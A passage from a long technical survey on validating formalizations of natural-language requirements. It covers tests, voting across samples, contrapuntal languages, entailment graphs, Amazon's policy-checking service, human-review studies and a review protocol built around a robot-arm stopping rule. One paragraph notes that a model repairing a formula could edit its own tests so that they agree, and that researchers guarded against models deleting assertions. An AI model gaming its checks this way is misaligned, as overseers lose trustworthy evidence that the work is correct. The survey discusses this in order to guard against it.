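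The work is a workshop preprint from June 2026, and it contains inconsistencies that a careful review should have caught. It gives the benchmark's size as 2,183 pairs, but its breakdown adds up to 2,132. The abstract reports a detection rate of 41.2% for type-checking, but the results table gives that rate for provability, and type-checking detected only 11.4%. The printed algorithm checks only whether probes follow from the formalization, not whether they imply it.

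One of its examples is also mistaken. The theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that a structure-preserving map sending only the identity to the identity never sends two different elements to the same one. The formalization replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. This version is false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that no probe could detect. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A probe about this map would have exposed the error. Probing by consequences is still sound, but its measured performance needs independent confirmation.

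### Where the expected answers come from

Someone or something has to decide the right answer for each test, and that decision can be wrong. When a specification fails a test, the test therefore needs checking too. In Lahiri's experiment, some of the strong Dafny specifications failed an admit test because people had made mistakes when copying the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

A trusted program can supply many expected answers, but then everything the program does counts as intended. The search method in Faria and colleagues' work returns the first occurrence of a value, although its description allows any occurrence. Expected answers taken from the code's output would have favoured the overly restrictive contract. For a new requirement, there may be no trusted program.

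The text doesn't always settle the answer either. The stopping rule, as worded, required the arm in trace C to stop because a person came within 2 m. An engineer might object that the person had already left and the operator had pressed reset, so there was no reason to stop. If the factory agrees, trace C becomes an admit test, which formula 3 passes and formula 4 fails. Such cases are worth putting to the people who wrote the requirement.

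A language model can also supply the answers, and in the Alloy study it rarely got them wrong. Over three runs, GPT-5 wrote 774 tests, and only 14 otherwise valid tests contradicted the reference formula. But 12 of the 14 came from two requirements, and the same misreadings occurred in all three runs. Nine concerned "A professor cannot teach colleagues". In the reference, "colleagues" means professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 took it to mean any other professor, as many students had. Errors can therefore be frequent on ambiguous requirements, where tests are needed most, even when the overall error rate is low.

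If the same model writes both the specification and the tests, such a misreading can affect both. A model that takes "colleagues" to mean all professors will probably write a formula that forbids too much, and then a reject test that the formula passes. Running the model again may not help, since GPT-5 repeated the mistake. The tests can still catch slips in notation, such as a reversed implication, because the model may understand a requirement and still write the wrong formula.

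If the model sees its formula before it writes the tests, it may work out the expected answers from the formula instead of the requirement. If it is allowed to edit the tests while repairing the formula, it can make the two agree by changing the tests. Faria and colleagues guarded against their models removing test assertions. Their tests came with the dataset, so the expected answers did not depend on the models' reading of the text.

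## Comparing formalizations made independently

Unlike testing, comparing several formalizations of the same text needs no right answers in advance, because a solver compares the formulas with each other. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. *Fix the vocabulary.* All the formulas have to use the same symbols, such as `near`, `stopped` and `reset`. A solver can't match up symbols that each sample invented for itself.
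2. *Sample.* A model formalizes the text several times in separate calls, or several models formalize it once each.
3. *Group.* A solver checks pairs of formulas for equivalence. Formulas that it proves equivalent form one group.
4. *Decide.* One rule is to accept the largest group, which amounts to a vote. A stricter rule is to accept a formula only if all the samples agree.
5. *Explain disagreements.* For any two groups, the solver looks for a case that one formula admits and the other rejects.

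The grouping comes from Li and colleagues' 2024 work on mathematical statements. They scored each candidate by the size of its group and combined that score with the embedding comparison. In VERIMED, Hall and Eiers used the same grouping to find ambiguous requirements rather than to choose a formula.

If the solver runs out of time comparing two equivalent formulas, they can end up in different groups, which makes agreement look weaker than it is.

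### A vote on the stopping rule

Suppose a model formalizes the stopping rule ten times. Six samples are equivalent to formula 3, two to formula 4, and one each to formulas 1 and 2, so a vote selects formula 3.

- Formula 3: `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped W reset))`
- Formula 4: `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped AND (stopped W reset)))`

The solver compares the two largest groups by running one query in each direction. `Formula 4 AND NOT formula 3` has no solution, so every run that satisfies formula 4 also satisfies formula 3. `Formula 3 AND NOT formula 4` does have a solution, so at least one run satisfies formula 3 but not formula 4. The solver could return trace C from the earlier tests, in which the operator presses reset while the arm is still moving.

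Using this run, people at the factory can resolve the disagreement without reading either formula. They only need to say whether the arm must still stop if the operator presses reset before it has stopped. If it must, formula 3 is wrong, no matter how many samples produced it.

The stricter rule would have accepted no formula here and raised the question. But if all ten samples had been equivalent to formula 3, both rules would have accepted it, and the solver would have had no different formula to compare it with. That could easily happen, because `stopped W reset` is a natural way to write "stay stopped until the operator resets it", and a model that writes it once will probably write it again.

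### Why samples share mistakes

Voting works well when mistakes are independent, because the wrong formulas then differ from one another and form small groups, while the right ones all fall into the same group. If the text causes the same mistake in every sample, the wrong formulas also fall into one group.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a classic experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Most of the programs were very reliable, but when tested on a million inputs, several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. This was at least partly because some cases are hard for everyone.

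Language models also make correlated errors. Dai and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), who compared hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of this agreement is due to chance, and the figure doesn't carry over to formulas. More worryingly, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Sampling from several companies' models is still better than sampling one model repeatedly, but it doesn't make the samples independent.

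Rewording the text before each sample is an easy way to add variety. Moore and Shah (2026), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, found that wording affects the output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts in Lean compiled 37.5% of the time with the original wording and 47.2% with Claude's own paraphrases. However, the models wrote the paraphrases from the reference formalizations, so the paraphrases may have contained part of the answer. Moore and Shah also measured only compilation and textual overlap with the reference, so their results don't show whether rewording makes errors in meaning less similar.

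### One requirement in two languages

A more radical way to vary the samples is to have the model write the formula in a different language. Dai and colleagues developed this approach after voting failed on tasks such as HumanEval/135, a function that returns the largest index at which a list decreases. They had Qwen3.6-Flash formalize it 30 times. The most common formula, which appeared in 8 samples, accepts −1 for every list. The correct formula appeared in 5, so a vote picks the wrong one.

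Yet the wrong formulas contained most of what the right one needed, such as the condition that the list decreases at a given index and the condition that it doesn't decrease at any later one. The method reuses such pieces:

1. The model writes ten formulas for the task in ordinary first-order logic. These are the seeds, and some or all of them may be wrong.
2. A program cuts the seeds into fragments, which become the building blocks of two new languages made for this task alone. Each block abbreviates a piece of ordinary logic, so a solver can still compare formulas across the two languages.
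3. The model formalizes the original text ten times in each language.
4. The method accepts a formula only if the solver proves it equivalent to a formula from the other language.

The program has to choose the cuts so that both languages can express every seed, but with a different structure. A small example with the robot arm's symbols shows what this means:

| | Building blocks | Structure of `near → stopped` |
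|---|---|---|
| Language A | "`near →` ___" and "`stopped`" | Two blocks, one inside the other |
| Language B | "___ `→` ___", "`near`" and "`stopped`" | Three blocks, two of them inside the third |

If the languages differed only in the names of their blocks, a model could write the same formula in both, symbol for symbol, and repeat any mistake. When their structures differ, the model has to work out separately how to express the requirement in each. Dai and colleagues call such pairs contrapuntal languages, after counterpoint in music, where independent melodies fit together. Ideally, both languages could express what the user intended, but no program can check that, so the seeds stand in for the intent.

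A simpler design would split the seeds at random and build one language from each half. On HumanEval/135, one of these languages produced no correct formula, so the seven correct formulas from the other had nothing to match. Both languages also produced the same wrong formula, which the method would have accepted. Contrapuntal languages handled the task correctly because both contained the fragments that restrict −1 to lists that never decrease.

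### How often the accepted formulas were correct

Dai and colleagues compared the method with voting and with the round trip, in which a model translates a formula back into natural language and then formalizes that text. Each method could use up to 30 model responses per task. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and from LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems.

They counted a formula as correct if it admitted every reference output and rejected a wrong output from every faulty program. HumanEval+ had about 5 faulty programs per task and LiveCodeBench had about 15. This standard is fairly lenient, since Richter and Wehrheim used a median of 55 faulty programs per problem. The table gives the share of accepted formulas that were correct, with every task weighted equally.

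| Tasks and model | No check | Round trip | Vote | Contrapuntal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 16.7% | 18.7% | 21.2% | 37.6% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 22.7% | 39.6% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 30.9% | 54.1% | 42.9% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 7.0% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 38.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 8.6% | 18.0% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
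| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 12.5% | 28.6% | 29.2% | 58.9% |

Contrapuntal languages did best in every row. On average they beat the round trip by 20.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 36) and voting by 22.1 (about 7 to 37), though these intervals are wide. The paper's abstract reports gains over the strongest competing method of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. These are relative gains, equivalent to about 5 and 14 percentage points, and they weight every accepted formula equally instead of every task.

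The percentages leave out tasks for which a method accepted nothing, and contrapuntal languages accepted nothing for most tasks. On HumanEval+, contrapuntal languages accepted a formula for 29.8% of tasks, compared with 73.3% for voting and 64.6% for the round trip. Only 39.2% of tasks had a correct formula among the initial samples, so voting and the round trip must have accepted wrong formulas for many of the rest. On LiveCodeBench, contrapuntal languages accepted a formula for 8.8% of tasks, voting for 48.8% and the round trip for 52.0%, while only 13.0% of tasks had a correct formula among the initial samples.

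Multiplying coverage by the average share of correct formulas gives a rough idea of what a user would get from 100 HumanEval+ tasks:

| Method | Correct formula | Formula not shown to be correct | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 24 | 40 | 35 |
| Vote | 24 | 49 | 27 |
| Contrapuntal | 15 | 15 | 70 |

Not every formula in the middle column is wrong, because the column includes some on which the solver ran out of time. Using contrapuntal languages yields fewer correct formulas but far fewer wrong ones. This is a good tradeoff for a safety specification, because a person can still handle a task left without a formula. But formulas that agreed across the two languages were correct only about half the time, so agreement alone is far from enough to justify accepting one.

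The comparison would be fairer if voting could also return no answer. In this experiment the largest group won no matter how small it was, so 8 of 30 samples were enough. Requiring a group of at least 20 would mean accepting fewer formulas and probably making fewer mistakes. Dai and colleagues don't report such a vote, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the two languages and how much from being stricter.

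### How much the two languages reduced shared errors

Dai and colleagues also measured directly whether the errors became less alike. They counted how many pairs of wrong formulas were equivalent, meaning that both were wrong in the same way.

| Tasks | Both formulas in ordinary logic | One formula in each contrapuntal language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |

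The drop on HumanEval+ is small. More than one in five pairs of wrong formulas still matched, even though the program had designed the languages to prevent such matches. The share of correct formulas rose by much more than this drop would suggest, so other parts of the method probably contributed, such as the building blocks, which give the model ready-made pieces of good formulas.

An experiment with randomly split seeds supports the claim that the languages' structure matters. Without the contrapuntal design, the share of accepted formulas that were correct fell by about a third, with every task weighted equally. But splitting the seeds also gave each language fewer fragments, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of structure either.

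Both languages still come from the same seeds, so if every seed is based on a misreading of the task, the blocks of both languages contain that misreading. Most of the wrong acceptances came from tasks with no correct seed, where the seeds also tended to agree more than usual.

The models were small, and a frontier model would presumably produce correct seeds for more tasks. But its remaining mistakes might be harder to separate if Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models applies to formulas. Token use is less of an obstacle, at 1.4 times that of voting and 2.5 times that of the round trip.

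HumanEval/154 shows why agreement among formalizations in a single language deserves suspicion. The task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another word ("bca" is a rotation of "abc"), but the text doesn't cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. Of 22 valid formulas in ordinary logic, 13 required the answer "true" in this case, which matches the benchmark, and only 2 required "false". In one contrapuntal language, all ten formulas required "true", while in the other, eight out of ten required "false". A user who had seen the formulas from only one of these two contrapuntal languages would have thought the matter settled, but comparing them reveals that the text leaves the answer open.

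### Three translations in a commercial product

Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses redundant translation to check chatbots' answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives detailed results. The service works in two stages.

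In the first stage, a language model translates the policy into logical rules and a list of variables. This happens once per policy, and people can correct the result. In the second stage, three language models separately translate each of the chatbot's answers. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes a premise about the visitor's money and a conclusion about entry. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premise and the policy.

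Before that, the solver compares the three translations. A translation supports the claim "if the premise holds, the conclusion holds" if it implies the claim and doesn't rule out the premise, since ruling out the premise would make the claim vacuous. By default, all three must support the claim. Otherwise, the service reports the answer as ambiguous and returns two of the translations with a case that fits one but not the other.

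The paper reports a "soundness" of 99.4%. This doesn't mean that 99.4% of the formulas were faithful, or that 99.4% of the approved answers were right. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among *all* decisions, including rejections. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. The underlying counts, from 563 questions with answers that they ran three times each, are more informative:

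| Translations | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 317 of 1,131 | 27 of 558 | 98.4% |
| Three, two must agree | 191 of 1,131 | 14 of 558 | 99.2% |
| Three, all must agree | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 99.4% |

Requiring all three to agree removed 63% of the wrong approvals but also 47% of the right ones, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. An and colleagues accept losing right approvals because a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a human agent, while a wrong approval might promise a customer a refund that the company doesn't owe.

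The three models translate only the answer, and all use the same policy rules. If a rule is wrong, they can agree perfectly and still approve a wrong answer. The test used rules that nobody had corrected, so some of the ten wrong approvals may come from errors in the rules rather than errors in translating the answers.

An and colleagues also found that models often disagree because of problems in the list of variables. Two variables may overlap in meaning, so that different models pick different ones, or the variable that the answer needs may be missing. In these cases, fixing the list helps more than revising the answer. Someone who sees sampled formalizations of a robot requirement disagree should therefore check whether the list contains both `stopped` and `motor_off`, for example, before concluding that the sentence is ambiguous.

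### Ordering the candidates by strength

A vote doesn't take into account how the groups relate logically. In the robot example, formula 4 is strictly stronger than formula 3, and this difference matters more for safety than the number of samples behind each formula. Acar and Goldweber use a solver to arrange the groups by these relations in an entailment graph, where an arrow leads from one formula to another if the first implies the second but not vice versa.

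One example is a rule for Amazon's cloud that every method (a kind of request the interface accepts) in an API stage must have logging enabled. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten formulas, which fell into four groups. The largest group, with four formulas, allowed a stage with no methods, because such a stage has no method without logging. The next largest, with three, required at least one method and logging for all of them. On Amazon's cloud, a stage with no logging configured breaks the rule, so choosing from the largest group by vote gives a formula that is too permissive.

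Acar and Goldweber's search moves from stronger formulas to weaker ones. Suppose a formula u is safe to enforce, meaning that it admits nothing the requirement forbids, and u implies a weaker formula v. Then v admits everything u admits, plus the cases that satisfy `v AND NOT u`, so v is safe exactly when the requirement permits all those extra cases. The solver works out the extra cases, and a language model judges whether the requirement permits them. The search moves to v if the model judges that they are all permitted, and otherwise stays at u.

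A second search, for people who rely on the requirement rather than enforce it, starts instead from the weakest formulas and finds the strongest ones that the requirement guarantees. The cases that satisfy the results of this search but not those of the first are the ones the candidates leave undecided. In the logging example, these are exactly the stages with no methods, so the question to ask is whether such a stage complies.

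If the model wrongly rejects the extra cases in the first search, the search stops early at a formula that may be too restrictive but is still safe. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts extra cases.

For the robot arm, formula 4 implies formulas 1 and 3, and formula 2 implies formula 3. Starting from formula 4, the search would ask about two kinds of run:

- Moving to formula 3 adds runs in which an early reset replaces stopping.
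- Moving to formula 1 adds runs in which the arm restarts beside a person without a reset.

If the model rejects both, the search stays at formula 4. No candidate is stronger than formula 2 either, so the search also starts there. It should first check whether formula 2 is safe by itself, which it isn't, because it also lets an early reset replace stopping. Acar and Goldweber's program skips this check and assumes that all the strongest candidates are safe, so it would return formula 2 alongside formula 4.

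The method was tested on 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud. For 44 of these, all the candidate formalizations were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert deployed real configurations to see what the cloud service accepted, then judged each method's choice. One of the methods, Universal Self-Consistency, shows a model all the candidates and has it pick the most consistent one.

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Too permissive | Rejected all candidates |
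|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| One question per candidate, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third row used the same model as the graph, but asked it whether each whole formula was safe instead of asking about the difference between two formulas. Its poor results suggest that the narrower questions are easier to answer, which is probably the most useful lesson for someone checking formulas by other means. Still, zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The comparison also excludes the 44 rules on which every candidate agreed. Users would feel safest about those rules, but comparing samples would not reveal a misreading that all the samples shared.

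In a larger test with 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber report that the method was safe on at least 149. A model flagged 13 suspicious choices, and the researchers inspected only those. In 3 of them, the model had wrongly accepted extra cases. In the other 10, none of the candidates was safe, and the researchers counted these as abstentions. But the program skips the opening question, so instead of abstaining it returned an unsafe formula each time. At least 13 of the program's 152 choices (8.6%) were therefore too permissive.

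The method's guarantee assumes that the model never wrongly accepts the extra cases. To test this on the 20 rules, the researchers had a solver check the 30 acceptances against the expert's formulas. It confirmed 22, refuted 1 and could not decide the other 7. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, judged the differences and flagged suspicious results in the larger test, so a misreading of the rule could affect all three steps.

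## Review by experts and by the people who wrote the requirement

People can help check a specification in two ways. They can read the formula and work out everything it allows, which requires knowing the notation. Or they can judge whether a single case is acceptable, which requires knowing the factory but not temporal logic. Anyone who reports that an expert reviewed a specification should say which of these the expert did, because people may be much better at one than the other.

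### How well people read temporal logic

Researchers often describe temporal logic as interpretable by humans. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors. So they tested it with 62 adults, 13 of whom they classed as familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, together with an STL specification that constrained the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue. The possible answers were "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy the specification" and "invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses".

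Participants answered 30 of these questions each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants were also biased towards approval. They accepted specifications more often than they rejected them, whether the specification was valid or allowed a losing plan. For a safety specification, wrongly accepting is worse than wrongly rejecting. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

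The questions presented the specification as a symbolic formula, indented English text or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. This matters for back-translation too, because readers may feel they understand a text better without judging it more accurately.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with the score was 0.28), but participants who had it were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

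### Making reviewers produce examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve on this with active learning, in the classroom sense of learning by doing. Two groups had to draw paths before answering: three that satisfied the specification and won the game to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program rejected any path that violated the specification. The other got no such feedback, and a control group drew no paths.

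| Group | Correct answers | Average time for ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% on average, and the overall average of 65% is not comparable with the earlier 45%. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up. A rough calculation puts the true effect of drawing paths with feedback between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 16, so the method may still be useful.

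The paths help to explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of them violated the specification, so many participants had misread it. Correct paths could also mislead participants. When a specification was invalid, the paths given with wrong answers satisfied it more often than those given with right answers. An invalid specification can still allow many winning paths, and a participant who found three had met the condition for answering "valid". Admit tests have the same weakness when used without reject tests.

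One participant did better by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This turns the review into a search for the worst behaviour that the specification allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do some of this searching by showing reviewers edge cases. STL is well suited to this because it can measure how narrowly a run satisfies a formula. For the robot arm, a run that narrowly satisfies the formula might have a person standing 2.01 m away while the arm keeps moving.

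### What the experiments don't show about trained reviewers

Neither experiment gives an error rate for professional reviewers. Most participants were members of the public who had just learned the notation. Even those who knew formal methods had not practised this task, and they worked on an invented game instead of a system they knew. In the second study, participants had at most a few minutes per question, with no colleague to ask and little at stake. The task was also harder in one respect than comparing a formula with a sentence, because participants had to work out what every permitted plan would lead to.

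But professional reviewers also work on longer specifications, and studies of trained people suggest that training doesn't remove the problem. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists who had learned the specification language Z sometimes fell back on habits from ordinary language, especially when the symbols referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In another study, students on a specification course explained individual Z symbols correctly 89% of the time, but incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

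Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and others, in which students and researchers who knew LTL decided whether a given run satisfied a formula. They did better than the participants in the capture-the-flag game, partly because they had only two answers to choose from. They still had more trouble with runs that violated the formula than with runs that satisfied it. In one of the three rounds, their accuracy on violating runs was not significantly better than chance.

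People can leave that last task to a program, which can match a recorded run against a formula exactly, but the program can't decide whether the run is acceptable.

### Errors in statements by people who knew Lean

*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 371 undergraduate exercises with formal statements. Annotators "proficient in Lean" formalized the exercises in Lean 3, an earlier version of the language. The paper's description of its data collection doesn't mention a second reader. Vishwakarma and the team behind the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 each later ported the collection to Lean 4.

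Poiroux and colleagues audited the ports and found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 31.8%. The ports were direct translations with minimal changes, so the original annotators probably made most of the mistakes. The audit is therefore also evidence about careful human formalization.

They went through the whole collection three times, and each round had three steps:

1. They read every statement.
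2. They ran an automatic prover and examined its proofs, to see whether any of them exploited a flaw that the reading had missed.
3. They searched for counterexamples and for hypotheses that contradict each other.

The 118 are only the mistakes that this procedure found, so the true number may be higher.

The original ProofNet paper contains an example simple enough to check by hand. The exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for at least one prime factor p of 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p. The Lean statement asks only for a natural number p and a normal Sylow p-subgroup, and omits the condition that p must be a prime that divides 312. A proof can therefore use p = 5, for which the only such subgroup contains just the identity and is always normal. The Lean statement is true but far easier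 to prove than the exercise, which takes some work. The informal proof printed beside the Lean statement is also wrong, since it begins with a group of order 351.

A reader can easily miss this, because the Lean statement contains the order, the subgroup and the word "normal", and nothing in it looks out of place. The prover in the second step of the audit is more likely to notice it, because a surprisingly short proof is a reason to look more closely.

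### Asking about one case

The second kind of review starts with a case and needs no formula on the page. The previous sections described how a solver finds a case that separates two formulas. Liu and colleagues build the question to the user into a tool called Monty, which formalizes English assertions about Java methods:

1. A language model writes five candidate formulas.
2. A test generator runs the method on many inputs and records whether each candidate always holds.
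3. A model scores each candidate by comparing its back-translation with the original clause by clause. Monty averages eight scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, and drops candidates below 0.6.
4. Among the rest, Monty keeps the best-scoring candidate that the code always satisfied and the best-scoring one that it violated.
5. If it has one of each, the test generator looks for an input on which the two differ and runs the method. The programmer then says whether the intended assertion holds for the result.

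The table gives the results with the open model gpt-oss. The last column counts the questions for which at least one of the two candidates was right.

| Assertions | First candidate correct | Monty's answers correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 that a model wrote from correct formulas | 85.3% | 92.8% | 9 |
| 20 about code with deliberate bugs | 60.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 66 that were deliberately wrong about the code | 54.5% | 61.3% | 5 |
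| 39 that one of the researchers wrote | 74.4% | 86.8% | 1 |

Monty's answers are more reliable partly because it sometimes returns no answer. Stronger models gain less from Monty. On 96 of the assertions, Claude Opus 4.8's first candidate was correct 90.6% of the time. When Monty used that model, 92.6% of the answers it returned were correct.

The clause-by-clause comparison helps modestly. Over all candidates, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.659, versus 0.622 for a model that compared the formula directly with the text. Its AUROC fell to 0.618 without the surrounding code and documentation, so much of its advantage seems to come from that context.

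The experiment provides little evidence about asking users, because it produced only 15 such questions in 541 tasks and no users took part. A program answered the questions from the correct formula, so it could not misunderstand them or hesitate. Monty still chose the wrong candidate for 2 of the 15. A correct answer to a question that separates the right formula from a wrong one should prevent this, so the fault was presumably elsewhere in the tool, perhaps in a failure to find a case that separates them.

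Programmers get few questions partly because of Monty's design. If the code is correct, the right formula and one that is too permissive both hold in every test, so they end up in the same group in step 4. Monty keeps the one with the higher score without showing the programmer a question about the difference. No question could reveal the difference anyway, because Monty uses only results that the method actually produces, and the two formulas differ on wrong results that correct code never produces. A specification that has to constrain future code, or a controller that nobody has built yet, needs questions about those results too. A solver can generate them because it works from the formulas alone.

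### A specification that users can read

Another approach is to make the formula itself readable. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, do this for Ansible, a language for configuring servers and other remote machines. Their system, Astrogator, checks AI-written Ansible programs against a "formal query", which reads like simple English but has an exact meaning. They argue that the user has to approve the query, since nobody else knows what the user intended.

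One of their examples is the request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". It could mean copying the file within the remote machine, from the controlling computer to the remote machine, or the other way round. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote code for the second, so comparing the six programs would not have revealed the ambiguity. The formal query names the machine at each end, as in "from remote /path/a to remote /path/b", so a user can see at once if either is wrong.

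The language avoids details that users are unlikely to know. For example, the numerical library numpy has the package name `python3-numpy` on the Debian operating system, but the query contains only "numpy", and a knowledge base supplies the package name. This keeps the query readable, but it puts part of the specification in the knowledge base, where the user won't see it, so somebody else has to check that part.

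A program can also satisfy the query while making choices that the query leaves open. It may assume that git is already installed on the machine, or it may install git, which needs administrator rights. Astrogator can list such assumptions so the user can confirm or reject them.

In tests on 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure the verifier and don't include the errors that users would make in approving queries. Councilman and colleagues left the translation of requests into queries to future work, and in the evaluation Astrogator accepted every program that satisfied the query, without asking anyone about its assumptions. The STL experiments are a reason for caution about users' approval, since English text didn't make participants more accurate. But an Ansible query usually describes a few actions, which are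 easier to picture than every path that a robot might take.

### Pressing reset while someone is still near

The robot arm shows how a question about one case can uncover something that neither the formula nor the text makes obvious. Formula 4 passed the tests with traces A, B and C:

`G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped AND (stopped W reset)))`

Now consider a fourth run:

- Trace D: A person is near from 0 to 3 s. The arm stops at 0.3 s. The operator presses reset at 2.0 s, while the person is still there. The arm moves from 2.0 s to 2.5 s, then stops and stays stopped.

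Formula 4 allows this run. After the reset, the arm no longer has to stay stopped. Every later moment with the person nearby starts a new half-second limit, and the stop at 2.5 s meets all of these limits. So each time the operator presses reset, the arm may move for up to half a second beside a person who never left.

The requirement doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. It says that the arm must stay stopped "until the operator resets it", and the operator has reset it. It also says that the arm must stop within 0.5 s when a person is near, and the arm does. The factory could reasonably give any of three answers:

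- The arm must not move at all until the person has left. Formula 4 is then too permissive.
- Half a second of movement is acceptable, because the operator can see the person. Formula 4 is then right about this case.
- The operator may restart the arm on purpose with someone beside it, for instance to teach it a new position. Formula 4 is then too restrictive, because it makes the arm stop again.

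If the factory gives the first answer, a small change is enough. A reset should count only when nobody is near:

5. `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped AND (stopped W (reset AND NOT near))))`

Formula 5 also deals with the jammed reset button, which now has no effect until the person leaves.

Comparing the four original candidates doesn't reliably reveal trace D, since formulas 1 and 3 also allow it and formula 2 rejects it only because no second reset follows. A reviewer can find it by thinking like the participant with the suicidal robot and describing a worrying outcome, such as "the arm is moving although a person has been near for the whole of the last second". The reviewer then has a solver look for a run that satisfies the formula and ends that way. The solver finds runs like trace D for formula 4, but formula 5 allows no run with that ending.

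The wording of the question also matters. "Is it acceptable for the arm to move briefly after a reset?" encourages people to say yes, and the first STL experiment suggests that they lean towards yes anyway. Siu and colleagues recommend having people choose between alternatives instead of approving a single one. In this case, the question could offer the factory the three outcomes above, in everyday words and without hinting at which one the current formula allows. It should also offer a fourth option, "we haven't decided", because that may be true.

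### A review protocol

The following steps turn these findings into a procedure. The evidence for some of them is indirect, but all take little effort compared with proving a system correct against the wrong formula.

1. *Write down the expected meaning before looking at the formula.* A page of concrete cases with verdicts is enough, provided that it includes awkward ones, such as a reset at the wrong moment. A reviewer who has already seen the formula may read the sentence in the way the formula does.
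2. *Read the definitions.* This includes what `stopped` and `near` stand for, and any conditions that the notation leaves implicit.
3. *Match the text and the formula in both directions.* Every condition in the text needs a counterpart in the formula. Every part of the formula needs a reason, either in the text or in a written assumption.
4. *Let software decide what the formula does with each case from step 1.* People make mistakes at this, and a solver doesn't get tired.
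5. *Look for a case that the formula allows and nobody would want.* Finding cases that behave well is not a substitute.
6. *Record the open questions, who answered them and for which version of the formula.* If the formula or a definition changes, the reviews that relied on it have to start again.

It also helps to have a second person do this separately. When Poiroux and colleagues graded formalizations by hand, they judged each one twice to reduce their own mistakes.

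For the robot arm, the list of open questions from step 6 might look like this:

| Question for the factory | What the answer changes |
|---|---|
| From which point on the arm do the 2 m start? | The definition of `near` |
| Does the operator count as a person? | The definition of `near` |
| Does "stopped" mean that the arm is still, or that its motor has no power? | The definition of `stopped` |
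| If the operator presses reset before the arm has stopped, must it still stop? | The choice between formulas 3 and 4 |
| May the arm move after a reset if someone is still near? | Whether to keep formula 4, use formula 5 or write a new one |

The answers can interact. Suppose the operator counts as a person and the reset button is less than 2 m from the arm. Under formula 5, pressing the button would never have any effect, because the operator is always within 2 m of the arm when pressing it. The factory would have to move the button or change one of its answers. A reviewer who considered each answer only on its own would miss this.

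### Reviewing a formalization of three million lines

AI systems can now produce far more formal text than anyone can read. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026), a team of mathematicians and engineers describes a Lean proof of about 2.8 million lines. The theorem is, roughly, that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can be shrunk to a point is a three-dimensional sphere. AI agents wrote most of the proof in slightly more than two weeks, after months of preparation.

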